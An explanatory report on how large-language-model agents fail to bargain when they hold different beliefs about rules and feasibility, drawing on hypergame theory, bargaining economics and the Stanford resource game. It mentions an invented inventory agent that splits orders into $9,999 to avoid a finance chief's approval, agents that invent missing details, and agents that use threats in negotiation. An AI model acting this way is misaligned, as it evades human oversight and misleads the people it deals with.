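# Misaligned mental models in multi-agent bargaining: when AI agents hold incompatible beliefs about rules and feasibility

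## What it means for bargaining agents to hold different models of a task

Misaligned mental models can cause bargaining between AI agents to fail. Two agents must agree on a joint plan but hold incompatible beliefs about the task's rules, how much of a resource there is, what the other side needs, or which plans are possible. Such agents can want the same outcome and still fail to reach it. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026), a Stanford study of agents that negotiate over shared resources, uses the phrase in this sense and distinguishes such misalignment from ordinary conflicts of preference, where both sides understand the task the same way and want the same scarce goods.

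The agents run on large language models, programs that take in and produce text. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes the cycle that turns such a model into an agent. The model plans a step, the surrounding software carries it out with the available tools, and the outcome returns to the model as input. The cycle repeats until the job is done. An agent therefore gets nearly all its information about its particular task from its input, which consists of its user's instructions, other agents' messages and the results of its own actions. Two agents with different inputs may understand the same task differently.

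Bargaining agents sometimes act for different people. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week in which the company's Claude models bought and sold the belongings of 69 of its employees. The agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000, writing their offers in ordinary language with no fixed protocol and never going back to their humans for approval. In other cases the agents work for one user and each does part of the job, as when a coding assistant hands pieces of a program to several worker agents at once. Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026) reports on a study of which agent gets the better price. A contest over price presupposes that both agents have the same deal in mind.

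### Task models, plans and talk

A *task model* (or mental model) is what an agent believes, rightly or wrongly, about the rules, the resource limits, each side's requirements and which joint plans are possible. Here, an agent believes that the limit is ten units if its proposals and actions make sense only on that assumption, whether or not it has an inner life.

A *feasible joint plan* is a combination of both agents' actions that the real rules and limits allow. For example, two flatmates who share one bathroom can both shower before work if one gets up earlier, but they cannot both shower at seven. The *joint optimum* is the feasible plan with the highest total reward. If one flatmate hates cooking and the other hates laundry, the optimum is for each to do the chore they mind less. Taking turns at both chores is also feasible, but it gives a lower total reward.

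*Private information* means facts that one agent has and the other lacks, such as the most a buyer would pay. *Theory of mind* is the ability to work out what others know, want and are likely to do. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) gives an invented example of what happens without theory of mind. A retailer's forecasting agent announces a 300 per cent jump in demand for retro game consoles. The inventory agent orders a huge stock based on current prices, while the pricing agent raises the price by 250 per cent. Neither considers how the other will respond to the forecast, and the consoles stay in the warehouse.

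*Cheap talk* means messages sent before a decision that are free to send and bind nobody. An example is two friends texting about which film to see before each buys a ticket. In Yao and colleagues' game, the agents exchange messages and then submit their purchases separately, without being bound by what they said. In their 2026 report, Reid and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for misrepresenting one's position to get a deal. The wider sense, which includes honest messages, is more useful here.

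### Common ground and the work of building it

In *Grounding in Communication*, Clark and Brennan (1991) describe how people handle the same problem whenever they do something together. Their account starts from *common ground*, the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that participants share and take each other to share. Two pianists playing a duet must have the same piece in mind, and each must be able to count on the other having it in mind. Participants have no single record of their common ground to consult. Each makes their own presuppositions about what is shared, and these vary from person to person, though usually not drastically (Clark and Schaefer, *Contributing to Discourse*, 1989).

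*Grounding* means adding to common ground and checking it. Brennan's *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers* describes two people, Don and Michael, arranging by email to meet at a restaurant. They may keep exchanging messages, or one may phone the other, until both can treat the plan as settled.

Clark and Brennan divide every contribution to a conversation into two phases. In the presentation phase, one person says something, and in the acceptance phase, the other gives evidence of having understood it. In one example, Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She says "have a car?", he says "yeah", and she then answers no. Although Alan uttered the question at the start, he did not succeed in asking it until Barbara understood it.

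Speakers need positive evidence that they have been understood. If they only watched for signs of trouble, they would often assume understanding with little reason. So they look for acknowledgements ("uh huh"), unbroken attention, and a next turn that fits the last one. In one recorded exchange, a speaker asks "Did you know mother had been drinking" and the other replies "I don't think, mother had been drinking at all". The reply shows that the question was understood and that the two disagree about a fact. Grounding an utterance establishes what the speaker meant, but not whether it is true, so two agents can ground a false statement as thoroughly as a true one.

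How much evidence of understanding partners need depends on what is at stake. They aim to understand each other "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes", and that criterion is stricter for a telephone number than for gossip. In British directory-enquiry calls, customers repeated the number back word for word more than 70 per cent of the time. Partners can also apply different criteria, as when a five-year-old thinks he has understood an instruction but his father still has serious doubts.

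Checking that both parties understand each other takes effort, and people try to minimize their combined effort. The amount depends on the medium. Face to face, a nod takes almost none. In a typed exchange, an acknowledgement is hard to time and may interrupt the other typist, and a reader of email has to remember what a message is answering. Agents that bargain in typed turns often have a limited number of them (five each per round in the game of Yao and colleagues), so each question such as "do you mean the whole day?" uses a turn that could have carried an offer. But unlike people in a spoken conversation, they can reread what the other side wrote.

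### Three outcomes of a mismatch

This report uses its own notation to distinguish differences in belief from differences in preference. Let F be the true set of feasible joint plans, F_A and F_B the sets that agents A and B believe to be feasible, and u_A and u_B their preferences, expressed as the value each agent puts on each plan. In a pure *preference conflict*, F_A = F_B = F, but u_A and u_B favour different plans. In a *model mismatch*, F_A and F_B differ, so at least one agent is wrong about what is possible, and neither has corrected the difference. Game theorists have a fuller formalism, hypergames, for players who each see a different game.

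Two neighbours have hired a van for a Saturday, and their agents are negotiating how to divide the time. The van is available from 9:00 to 17:00, so a plan that gives the neighbours a and b hours is feasible when a + b ≤ 8. If both agents know this and each wants the van for five hours, they have a preference conflict, because they want ten hours in total and only eight are available. Learning more about the van would not resolve it.

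When the agents' beliefs differ, they can knowingly agree only on plans that lie in both F_A and F_B. This assumes that each agent is honest, accepts only plans it believes feasible, and does not revise its beliefs while bargaining. The overlap can exclude plans that the rules allow and include plans that the rules forbid.

*False conflict* arises when an agent's model leaves out feasible plans. For example, A and B share a hired van for eight hours, and each wants it for four. The plan (4, 4) would satisfy both. B knows when the van is due back, but A wrongly believes it is due at 14:00, which would leave only five hours. A therefore rejects (4, 4) as impossible, and the two start to haggle over a shortage that does not exist. If they settle on two and a half hours each, both get less than they wanted and the van sits unused for three hours. This loss can go unnoticed, because anyone reading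 the transcript without the hire contract would see a fair compromise.

The opposite error leads both agents to accept a *forbidden plan*. Suppose A believes that the van is due back at 19:00 and B believes 21:00. They agree on five hours each and return it two hours late. Both agents must have misjudged the plan, since it lies in F_A and F_B but outside F. If either had a correct model, it would have refused. In the limiting case, both hold the same false belief, so F_A = F_B but neither equals F. Comparing their beliefs with each other then can't reveal the error, because the beliefs match, and someone has to check them against the rules.

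*False agreement* arises when agents accept the same words but understand them as different plans. For example, A knows the van is due back at 17:00, but B thinks it is due at 21:00. A writes, "Let's split the day in half, I'll go first," and B accepts. A takes this to mean a handover at 13:00, while B, who has a twelve-hour day in mind, expects it at 15:00. A brings the van back at 13:00, it stands idle for two hours, and B then drives off expecting to keep it until four hours past the deadline. Each agent has carried out its half of a different plan, and neither agreed to the resulting combination.

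Ambiguous wording can give agents different models of a task even when they agree about every limit. In their 2026 report, Reid and colleagues imagine a buyer's agent and a supplier's agent that share an order record for coffee, with quantity 18 and delivery date 03-07-2026. The buyer's agent takes it to mean 18 bags on 7 March, and the supplier's agent takes it to mean 18 crates on 3 July. The form's named fields didn't prevent this because the two organisations had never agreed what the entries meant. The 2025 report by Reid and colleagues has a case with higher stakes. An agent that manages a power grid reports that a substation is "stable", meaning out of immediate danger but still fragile. The agent that writes public announcements takes the word to mean fixed and invites residents to resume normal use, and the surge in demand causes a second blackout.

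### Lacking a fact and believing a falsehood

The sets F_A and F_B represent each agent's settled beliefs, but an agent may not have any. An agent that does not know whether the van is due at 14:00 or 17:00 lacks information but holds no false belief. It can ask, or it can propose a plan that works either way, such as two hours each. Private information leads to a mismatch when the agent without it guesses wrong and treats the guess as known.

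In their 2026 report, Reid and colleagues use an invented booking system to illustrate how a missing fact can lead to a false belief. A contractor asks a company chatbot for a trip to a conference in Sydney, and the chatbot passes on the request in a sentence that leaves out the departure airport. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from head office and buys a business-class fare from the wrong city. In a second version, the chatbot has to fill in a form and leaves the departure field empty, so the booking agent stops and asks. The same fact is missing in both versions, but the booking agent acts on a false assumption only in the first. Reid and colleagues warned in 2025 that language models may invent details that an ambiguous message leaves out.

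It can be hard to tell from an agent's actions whether it held a false belief or never considered the question. In Anthropic's office market, one agent bought its user a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. The agents had only an interview of less than ten minutes to go on and could not ask further questions once trading began. The purchase doesn't show whether this agent assumed he had no such board or never considered whether he did.

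### The counterfactual test

One can test whether a mismatch caused a failure by giving both agents the true model, so that F_A = F_B = F, and running the bargaining again with their preferences u_A and u_B unchanged. If the failure disappears, the mismatch caused it. Telling the neighbours the correct return time ends their dispute at once if each wants four hours, but the dispute continues if each wants five.

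The test is harder to apply to real agents. Language models do not give the same answer every time, so experimenters have to compare failure rates over many runs. An agent may ignore a fact it is given, which leaves its task model unchanged. True information can also shift bargaining power. A seller who learns that the buyer must have the goods by Friday may hold out for more, even though neither side's preferences have changed. A failure that persists through the test may still have a cause other than conflicting preferences. The agents may be unable to find a good plan even with all the facts, which experimenters check with a *solo baseline*, the score of one agent that has all the information. They may also agree to a good plan and then not follow it.

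Often both causes are present. Suppose each neighbour wants the van for five hours, and A believes it is due back at 14:00, which leaves only five hours to share. A sees a shortfall of five hours. The van is actually available for eight hours, so correcting A's belief reduces the shortfall to two hours, but the neighbours still have a real conflict over those two.

A conflict of preferences can also create a mismatch in beliefs, as when an agent that wants more than its share overstates its needs and the other side believes it. A listener who suspects overstatement may start to discount true statements too, since nothing binds the speaker to tell the truth, and then the mismatch persists even after an honest attempt to correct it. Opposed aims can also do harm when both agents understand the task in the same way. In a 2025 report, Reid and colleagues imagine an inventory agent whose target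 is full shelves and a cash-flow agent whose target is to keep little money tied up in stock. When the cash-flow agent demands the finance chief's approval for any order above $10,000, the inventory agent, which understands the rule exactly as the cash-flow agent does, starts placing orders of $9,999.

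## Earlier theory and human experiments on bargainers who see different problems

In the 1970s, operational researchers began to model conflicts in which each player has its own version of the game. Economists later worked out what happens when two bargainers disagree about who holds the stronger position. Psychologists trained pairs of people to interpret the same evidence differently, then watched them try to reach a joint answer. Other researchers counted how often negotiators overlook an issue on which they want the same thing. All of these researchers needed a way to distinguish mistaken beliefs from conflicting interests.

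### Hypergames

Standard game theory describes a game by its players, the actions open to them and their preferences over the outcomes, and it usually assumes that every player knows all three. Peter Bennett dropped that assumption in 1977 and gave each player a separate game. Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis (2025), in *A Survey on Hypergame Theory*, write a hypergame as H = (N, {G_i}), where N is the set of players and G_i is the game as player i perceives it. Each G_i contains the players i believes are involved, the actions i believes each of them can take, and the way i believes each of them ranks the outcomes. The survey's running example is a game of rock-paper-scissors in which one player does not know that scissors is allowed. Paper can't lose in the game that player sees, so the player has good reason to choose it and to expect the opponent to do the same.

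The sets F_A and F_B, which represent what each agent thinks is possible, are a simplified version of this that leaves out what each agent thinks the other wants. Kovach, Gibson and Lamont (2015), in *Hypergame Theory*, list the errors that the full version can represent: a player may be wrong about the others' preferences, the actions open to them, who is playing, or several of these at once. Trencsenyi and colleagues also distinguish a perception that omits something real from one that includes something unreal. The neighbour who thinks the van is due back at 14:00 makes the first kind of error, and the one who thinks it is due at 21:00 makes the second.

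Hypergames come in levels. At level 0, everyone sees the same game. At level 1, the players see different games and nobody knows it. At level 2, at least one player knows that the games differ and can plan around the other's mistake. At level 3, a player also has beliefs about how the others perceive each player's game. A full level-3 hypergame with two players contains eight separate games, and few analysts go beyond level 3.

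### The Fall of France

Bennett and Malcolm Dando published the best-known application in 1979, an analysis of the German invasion of France in 1940, which Brumley (2003) retells in *HYPANT*. The French command believed that Germany could attack either in the north, through Belgium, or in the south, at the fortifications of the Maginot Line. It planned to send troops north to meet the first attack, or to move the same troops south to hold the fortifications against the second. France had dismissed a third route, through the Ardennes, as infeasible, and Germany took it. Bennett and Dando argued that the French plan was sound game theory, because it covered every attack in the game France thought it was playing.

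*Hypergame Rationalisability* (Trencsenyi, 2025) reconstructs the analysis with the rankings below. The first number in each cell is Germany's ranking and the second is France's, with higher numbers being better. The two add up to five because Bennett and Dando assumed that whatever was good for one side was equally bad for the other.

| | France reinforces the Maginot Line | France reinforces the north | France prepares a counter-attack in the Ardennes |
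|---|---|---|---|
| Germany attacks the Maginot Line | 1, 4 | 2, 3 | 2, 3 |
| Germany attacks the north | 4, 1 | 3, 2 | 3, 2 |
| Germany attacks through the Ardennes | 3, 2 | 5, 0 | 2, 3 |

The game as France saw it had only the first two rows and columns. By leaving out the German attack, the French command also left out its own reply to it. In that smaller game, Germany does better attacking in the north whatever France does (4 rather than 1, or 3 rather than 2), and France's best reply to a northern attack is to reinforce the north. These two moves form a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning neither side could gain by changing its move alone. France therefore expected the outcome in the cell marked 3, 2.

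The German choice needs a further assumption, that Germany was certain France would go north. Given that belief, its best move was the Ardennes, for a 5 instead of a 3. If Germany had instead thought that France saw the danger and was still free to choose between its two positions, no pair of moves would be stable. An attack in the north draws the French north, which makes the Ardennes attractive, which draws the French back towards the Maginot Line, which makes the north attractive again. Trencsenyi wrote a program that goes through every game a player might have had in mind and keeps those in which the player's actual move belongs to an equilibrium. For the Ardennes attack, it keeps only games in which Germany believed that France would certainly go north. Bennett and Dando had reached the same answer by hand, assuming that German intelligence knew the French plan.

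This is a level-2 hypergame because the players saw different games and only Germany knew it. The outcome, 5 for Germany and 0 for France, was not in the game France saw. Hypergame theorists call such an event a *strategic surprise*.

If France had seen the missing row and column of the table, with all the rankings unchanged, the only equilibrium would have been a German attack in the north with France ready to counter-attack in the Ardennes. That cell is also marked 3, 2, so a fully informed France would have done as well as the real France expected to. The false belief therefore accounts for the drop from 2 to 0. These numbers are ranks, so they show that the result was worse for France but not how much worse. Correcting the belief would not have removed the conflict, since the two sides would still have wanted opposite things in every cell.

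In 1984, Niall Fraser and Keith Hipel analysed the same campaign with a different test of stability, in which a player refrains from a tempting move if the opponent could answer it with something worse. They found a second stable outcome, in which France defends the Maginot Line and Germany still comes through the Ardennes, and Brumley's program reproduced their results. On the rankings in the table, that outcome is not stable, because Germany would do better to switch to the north. In both analyses, the surprise comes from the same missing option, but they differ on which other outcomes were possible.

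Brumley's thesis also covers the Normandy landings of 1944, where the false belief was about the other side's preferences rather than its options. Both sides knew that the Allies could invade at Normandy or Calais and that Germany could defend either. The Allies used tricks such as letting the Germans find out about Allied purchases of maps of the Calais region, and Germany came to believe that Calais was the target and Normandy the feint. Knowing the possible plans did not protect the German command, because it was wrong about which one the Allies preferred.

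### What hypergames leave open

Hypergames are an alternative to an older approach to incomplete knowledge, which John Harsanyi developed in the 1960s. His players assign probabilities to all the games they might be in. Bennett objected that people in real conflicts do not reason like this. The French case suggests a more specific reason to use both approaches. A player who gives the Ardennes route a 5 per cent chance lacks information and may post a lookout. France had not considered the route at all, so it had no probability to update when evidence arrived.

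This extra freedom lets an analyst explain almost any behaviour by choosing suitable beliefs. Trencsenyi's other example shows how large the choice can be. In the prisoner's dilemma each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Selfish players defect. Suppose an observer sees both cooperate and assumes that each player is selfish, altruistic, hostile or cooperative. Cooperating makes sense only for a player who prefers mutual cooperation to exploiting the other, as altruistic and cooperative players do. Each player may hold either of these attitudes and may expect either in the other, which makes four possible games per player and sixteen pairs, all consistent with what the observer saw. In four pairs both players judge each other correctly, and in the other twelve at least one is mistaken, so behaviour alone cannot establish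 whether there was any misperception. The French analysis avoids this problem only because Bennett and Dando fixed the rankings beforehand and let only the options vary.

A second difficulty is that false beliefs can persist. *Hypergames 101*, an introduction published on the Alignment Forum, distinguishes equilibria that preserve a hypergame from those that destroy it. If an outcome looks stable to every player, nobody learns anything unexpected from it and the mistaken beliefs remain. An agent that returns the van at 14:00, believing it due then, gets no sign that it could have kept it until 17:00. The Ardennes attack destroyed the hypergame, because France learned of its error at once, though too late to act on it. Kovach and colleagues describe work by Bahman Gharesifard and Jorge Cortés on players who meet repeatedly and revise their beliefs after seeing each other's moves. In one of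 their methods, a player who sees an unexpected move swaps outcomes in the ranking it had attributed to the opponent. This reduces the misperception, but the swap ignores the other outcomes, so it can leave the ranking inconsistent.

Most of the hypergame literature is about adversaries. Trencsenyi and colleagues searched for hypergame papers up to April 2026, found 380, and kept the 49 whose models could guide an agent's own decisions. The largest field among these is cybersecurity, where the models involve defenders who use decoys to mislead attackers. Nearly half of the 49 are purely theoretical, and of the 15 closest to practical use, nine use simplified versions of the theory. Trencsenyi and colleagues identify misalignment between agents as a largely unexplored application. Some work has addressed bargaining. Kovach and colleagues describe a procedure by Hipel and Dagnino for negotiations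 in which one or more parties misperceive the situation. Hipel and Dagnino applied it to a landfill dispute between the city of Eau Claire and the town of Seymour in Wisconsin.

### Bargaining without a common prior

Two bargainers can also know all the options but disagree about the odds. Economists usually assume a *common prior*, which means that two people's probabilities differ only because they have observed different things. In *Bargaining Without a Common Prior* (2003), the economist Muhamet Yildiz asked what happens when bargainers simply hold different beliefs about their bargaining power and both know they disagree.

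In Yildiz's model, two people divide a sum of money, say 100. On each date, one of them proposes a split. If the other refuses, they wait until the next date, which costs them both. Bargaining power comes from being the one who proposes. On the last date, the proposer can take the whole 100 because the other has nothing to gain by refusing.

Ali (2006) uses a two-date example to show how optimism delays agreement. In an example of this kind, two people are dividing 100, money loses 30 per cent of its value between the dates, and each person is certain of being the proposer on the second date. Each expects to get 100 then, which is worth 70 on the first date, so neither will accept less than 70 on the first date. No split of 100 gives both of them 70, so the first date passes without a deal. On the second date, the proposer takes everything and the other person gets nothing. The two agree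 on the amount to be divided, the rules and which splits are possible, but they disagree about who will propose on the second date.

Older accounts of strikes and lawsuits stopped at about this point, concluding that the two sides don't settle because each overrates its prospects. Yildiz found that this argument depends on there being only two dates. With one more date at the beginning, each person still expects to take everything on the last date, and both foresee that they won't agree on the middle one. The 100 each expects is now two dates away, so it is worth only 49 today. The two claims total 98, which is less than the 100 available, so a deal is possible. Whoever proposes first offers 49 and keeps 51, and the other accepts immediately, even though both are as optimistic as before.

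More patient bargainers agree at once only if the deadline is further off. If money loses 10 per cent of its value from one date to the next, the hope of taking everything at the deadline is worth 53 per cent of the full amount today when the deadline is six dates away, and 48 per cent when it is seven dates away. Two people will wait for the deadline if it is six or fewer dates away and agree at once if it is seven or more.

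A little algebra shows why it stays that way. Let δ be the share of its value that money keeps from one date to the next, and let x be the fraction of the pie that each person expects from waiting. They can agree when 2x is at most 1, and the proposer then offers the other x and keeps 1 − x. One date earlier, each person expects to be that proposer, so waiting is worth δ(1 − x). Going backwards from the deadline, x shrinks by a factor of δ at each step until it first drops below one half, when it is still at least δ/2. From there, for any δ below 1, δ(1 − x) is more than δ/2 and at most δ(1 − δ/2), which is less than one half. So x stays below one half, and the two agree at every earlier date as well.

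This covers only the extreme case in which both are certain of proposing on every future date. Under Yildiz's more general theorem, two parties agree immediately in equilibrium if both will remain sufficiently optimistic for a sufficiently long time. A person who expects the other to stay stubborn for a long time cannot also expect a generous deal soon, and so has little to wait for. With three parties who must all consent, this result can fail. Suppose three equally optimistic people divide 100, which loses 10 per cent of its value per date. Counting back from the end, they would first agree at eleven steps, when waiting is worth just over 31 to each of them and the proposer keeps 37. One date earlier, each of the three expects to be that proposer, which is worth 33.5 to each. Together these expectations add up to slightly more than 100, so they wait.

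Optimism causes delay near a deadline. In *Durability, Deadline, and Election Effects in Bargaining*, Simsek and Yildiz (2014) link this delay to the familiar pattern of last-minute settlements. They find a similar delay before elections, when each party expects to win and then bargain from a stronger position.

Optimism also causes delay when the parties expect to learn. In *Waiting to Persuade* (2004), Yildiz shows that a bargainer who is convinced of having the stronger position, and knows that the other side disagrees, can have a reason to wait for evidence that will change the other side's mind. Suppose an independent report due tomorrow will show which of two sides is stronger, and both will accept it. The stronger side will then get 80 and the weaker 20. Each side is 90 per cent sure that the report will favour it, so each expects 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 20 = 74. If a day's delay reduces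 the value by 5 per cent, that is worth about 70 today. Each side therefore again claims about 70 of the 100 available, but here a longer horizon does not remove the conflict, because the expected gain depends on the report and not on the deadline. Waiting makes sense only if the report could change the other side's beliefs.

In a later review, *Bargaining with Optimism*, Yildiz (2011) points out that such delays can be very costly and that both parties may foresee them from the start. Talking about the disagreement does not help by itself, since each side has already heard the other's opinion and considers it wrong. A contract whose terms depend on later events may help. In *Bargaining over Risky Assets*, Yildiz shows that immediate agreement is always an equilibrium if the parties can write every efficient deal, including contracts of this kind. In the example, they could agree today that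 whoever the report favours gets 80. Each side expects 74 from this contract, and both avoid the loss from delay without having to agree on the odds.

The theory separates belief from interest. Both people want as much of the money as they can get, so their interests conflict completely over the split, but with a common prior and the same information they would settle on the first date. All the delay therefore comes from their beliefs. Belief and interest are much harder to separate in an actual dispute. A litigant who says "we will win" may believe it, or may be bluffing to get a better offer. The model rules out bluffing because it assumes that each side knows what the other believes. People also tend to overrate the side they are on, so their beliefs are not always independent of their interests.

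### Hammond and Brehmer: disagreement without a conflict of interest

The American psychologist Kenneth Hammond studied disagreement between people who had nothing to gain from it. In experiments that began in the 1960s, he trained pairs of people to make the same judgement from the same evidence by different rules, then brought them together. He called the resulting disagreement *cognitive conflict*. In one version, people used two cues, the freedom of a country's elections and the extent of state control, to estimate how democratic its institutions were. During training, each person worked alone on a series of cases and saw the right answer after each. Elections alone predicted the answer in one person's cases, and state control alone predicted it in the other's.

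The partners then met and worked through new cases in which both cues mattered. On each case they first wrote separate estimates, then showed them to each other and talked until they agreed on a joint estimate. Each then made a second estimate in private, so the experimenter could distinguish a change of mind from a polite concession. Finally they saw the correct answer. Both did best by being accurate, and neither knew the other's training had differed.

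One might expect such a disagreement to fade quickly. The partners had no reason to hold out, they could talk freely, and they had the correct answer after every case. But the Swedish psychologist Berndt Brehmer, reviewing these experiments in 1976, reported that the disagreement shrank little, although its causes changed completely. To show this he split it into two parts. Ignoring a term that is usually small, the correlation between two people's judgements is

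r = G × R₁ × R₂

where G measures how similar their rules are, and R₁ and R₂ measure how consistently each person applies their own rule. Two people can disagree because their rules differ (a low G) or because one or both apply a rule unevenly (a low R).

At first the partners consistently applied different rules. Over time their rules became more alike, but each person applied them less consistently. In a hypothetical example, if the similarity between their rules (G) is 0.3 and each person's consistency is 0.95, their judgments correlate at 0.27. If G rises to 0.9 but each person's consistency falls to 0.55, the correlation is still 0.27. The partners now understand the problem in almost the same way, but their judgments agree no more closely than before.

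In Brehmer's explanation, people stop relying on their old cue faster than they learn to use the new one, so for a time they have no firm rule. When the cues predict the answer only loosely, people also apply even a correct rule inconsistently, so some disagreement remains after the original difference has gone. On this account, the dispute can continue without stubbornness or self-interest.

Someone who hears a partner accept a principle and then contradict it when judging the next case can easily suspect bad faith. Hammond and Brehmer argued in a 1973 essay on distrust between nations that people do not notice their own inconsistency and attribute other people's to hidden motives. A purely cognitive conflict can therefore come to look like a conflict of interest to both parties, and after enough mutual suspicion it may become one.

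Of the work in this section, Hammond's design best separates misperception from conflicting interests, because the experimenter creates the difference in beliefs and gives both partners the same goal. However, the partners don't bargain. Nothing is scarce, no one can profit from hiding information, and the partners learn the correct answer after every attempt, which few negotiators can count on. They may also share a goal less fully than the payoffs suggest, because people may care about having been right or about not giving in to a stranger. The experiments show that disagreement can last without a conflict of interest, but not how much differences in understanding matter when interests do conflict.

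### Negotiators who miss what they have in common

In *Social Perception in Negotiation* (1990), Leigh Thompson and Reid Hastie measured beliefs in a bargaining task. Pairs of people played the buyer and seller of a car and settled several issues at once, such as the financing and the delivery date. Each player had a private table showing how many points every possible settlement was worth to them. The experimenters wrote the tables, so they knew where the players' interests clashed. Some issues mattered more to one side than to the other, so players could trade a concession on one for a concession on another. The experimenters could also make an issue *compatible*, meaning that the same settlement was best for both players.

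Thompson and Hastie asked the players to estimate the other side's table at several stages of the negotiation, which recorded each player's beliefs separately from the deal the pair reached. They distinguished two mistakes. Players could assume that the other side cared most about the same issues as they did, and so miss useful trades. They could also assume that the two sides wanted opposite things on an issue where they wanted the same thing. About two-thirds of the players began by expecting the other side's interests to be completely opposed to their own, a belief now known as the *fixed-pie* assumption. Many never corrected it, and those who did mostly did so within the first five minutes. Players who had a more accurate picture by then went on to earn more points.

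In an invented example of the second mistake, an employer and a new recruit both want the job to begin on 1 June. Each gets 400 points for that date, 200 for 1 July and nothing for 1 August. The recruit assumes that the employer wants August and offers July as a compromise. The employer, who assumes that the recruit wants August, is relieved and accepts. Each has given up 200 points and believes that the other made a concession. This false conflict differs slightly from the one over the hired van, because both sides know that 1 June is possible but are wrong about what the other wants.

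In 1996 Thompson and Dennis Hrebec called a deal a *lose-lose agreement* if both sides liked it less than another available deal. They combined the results of 32 experiments with more than 5,000 participants. Negotiators failed to realise that they had compatible interests about half of the time, and they reached a lose-lose agreement about a fifth of the time.

The gap between these two figures matters to anyone trying to detect misperception from results. A negotiator can get the best settlement on a compatible issue without realizing that it is compatible. If the recruit asks for 1 June, the employer says yes, and the recruit leaves thinking that the employer gave way, the deal is the best one possible but the recruit is still wrong about what the employer wanted. Someone who counted only bad deals would miss more than half of the false beliefs. The recruit may also later offer something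 in return for a concession that the employer never made.

On a compatible issue, both sides want the same outcome, so opposed preferences over that issue cannot explain a loss there. But negotiators settle it together with issues on which they do compete, which gives them a motive to hide what they want. An employer who has worked out that both sides want 1 June may pretend to prefer August so that it can "concede" June in exchange for a lower salary. If the recruit offers to meet halfway on the date, the pair can end up with a lose-lose agreement. The final deal looks the same whether both were mistaken about each other's preferences or one was bluffing. The estimates that Thompson and Hastie collected can distinguish these cases if players report their beliefs honestly to the experimenter, since a bluffer knows what the other side wants.

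The fixed-pie assumption is also an understandable starting point. On many issues, such as price, a buyer and a seller do want opposite things, and neither can see the other's payoff table. The harm comes from never checking the assumption, which a pair could often do by asking one question about the date.

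## The Stanford resource game: measuring incompatible beliefs in negotiation

Thompson and Hastie could identify a negotiator's false beliefs because they had written both sides' payoff tables. Yao and colleagues built a game for language models on the same principle. Two agents buy from a shared stock of resources, and each has its own projects to spend them on. The researchers know both sets of projects, so they can calculate the best joint plan and check what each agent says against the facts. They also kept each agent's private reasoning, which nobody has for human negotiators. Another language model labelled every round of play, and one label was "misaligned mental models".

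### The rules

Each game has four rounds. Each round offers three resources for sale, ten units of the first two and six of the third, at prices of 1, 1.5 and 3. The resources have themed names, such as wood, stone and gold, that change from game to game. Each agent has 18 to spend and may buy at most two kinds of resource. Neither money nor resources carry over to the next round.

Each agent has three projects. Each run of a project needs a fixed set of resources and earns points, for example 15 points for five wood and three gold. An agent can repeat a project as often as its resources allow, but an incomplete run earns nothing. Each agent sees only its own projects. Its instructions state that the other party's projects have different requirements and rewards, and that its goal is to maximize its own total points over all rounds.

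Before buying, the agents take turns writing messages, up to five each. Each also has a private scratchpad. They then submit their purchases separately. An agent may buy before using all its messages, and its partner then learns that the purchase is final but not what is in it. If the two orders together exceed the supply of any resource (an *overdraw*), the game cancels the round and both agents score zero. After each round, both agents see what the other bought but not what it earned.

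Five messages per agent should be enough to agree on a plan. Yao and colleagues argue that the agents need at least three messages in total: one agent describes its projects, the other works out a plan that suits both, and the first checks the plan and confirms it. The third message serves as Clark and Brennan's acceptance phase. Even agents with fully compatible goals need it, because there may be several good plans and they have to choose the same one.

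To control how far the agents' interests conflict, the researchers used a *compatibility ratio*, M/C. M is the most the two agents can earn together, and C is the sum of what each could earn with the whole stock to itself. At 1.0, both can get their best result at once. At 0.5, they can earn only as much together as one could alone. A search program started from random projects and altered them until the ratio came within 0.05 of 0.5, 0.8 or 1.0. It also ensured that both agents could earn the same amount alone and that the best joint plan could favour either of them.

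The researchers used the solo baseline to select scenarios, keeping one only if every model in the study found the best joint plan by itself, given all the information and a single attempt. This rules out scenarios that are too hard for the models, but it is weaker evidence that they would solve the remaining ones every time, since one success doesn't show how often a model fails. The final pool was also small, with 15 scenarios in all and only four at the lowest ratio.

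### Results with and without talk

Yao and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 Mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash in all six pairings, including each model with a copy of itself. Besides the ratio, they varied whether the projects changed between rounds and whether one agent lost its memory of earlier rounds. They ran ten games per pairing in each of 12 conditions, for a total of 720 games and 2,880 rounds.

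They also had each model play a copy of itself without messages. The table compares these silent games with those in which copies of the same model could talk.

| Compatibility ratio | Messages allowed | Overdrawn rounds | Share of best joint reward earned | Rounds at the joint optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | No | 78.2% | 18.0% | 7.5% |
| 0.5 | Yes | 30.5% | 63.2% | 33.0% |
| 0.8 | No | 67.0% | 29.0% | 18.8% |
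| 0.8 | Yes | 18.8% | 75.3% | 54.7% |
| 1.0 | No | 38.5% | 56.8% | 39.7% |
| 1.0 | Yes | 8.8% | 87.2% | 70.2% |

Talking helped a great deal at every ratio, even though the agents' messages weren't binding. The rows for a ratio of 1.0 are the most informative about misunderstanding, because neither agent has to give anything up at that ratio. Pairs that didn't talk still overdrew in more than a third of rounds, since each agent could pick a plan that was good for both while the other picked a different one. Pairs that talked still missed the joint optimum in three rounds out of ten. Opposed interests can't explain these failures, but the agents don't know at the start that their interests are compatible and may bargain as if they were not.

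Performance varied widely between pairs. At a ratio of 1.0, two copies of GPT-5 Mini reached the optimum in 86.9 per cent of rounds and two copies of Qwen in 43.8 per cent. Models gained no advantage from playing against copies of themselves when interests clashed. At a ratio of 0.5, two copies of Sonnet overdrew in 30.0 per cent of rounds and two copies of GPT-5 Mini in 22.7 per cent, but Sonnet and GPT-5 Mini together overdrew in only 10.6 per cent. The researchers suggest that the two models' negotiating styles complement each other, with Sonnet appealing to fairness and GPT-5 Mini making more threats.

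In over 80 per cent of the games, the pair reached the joint optimum in at least one round, and 83.3 per cent of the rounds that followed an overdraw produced a positive score.

### One scenario in detail

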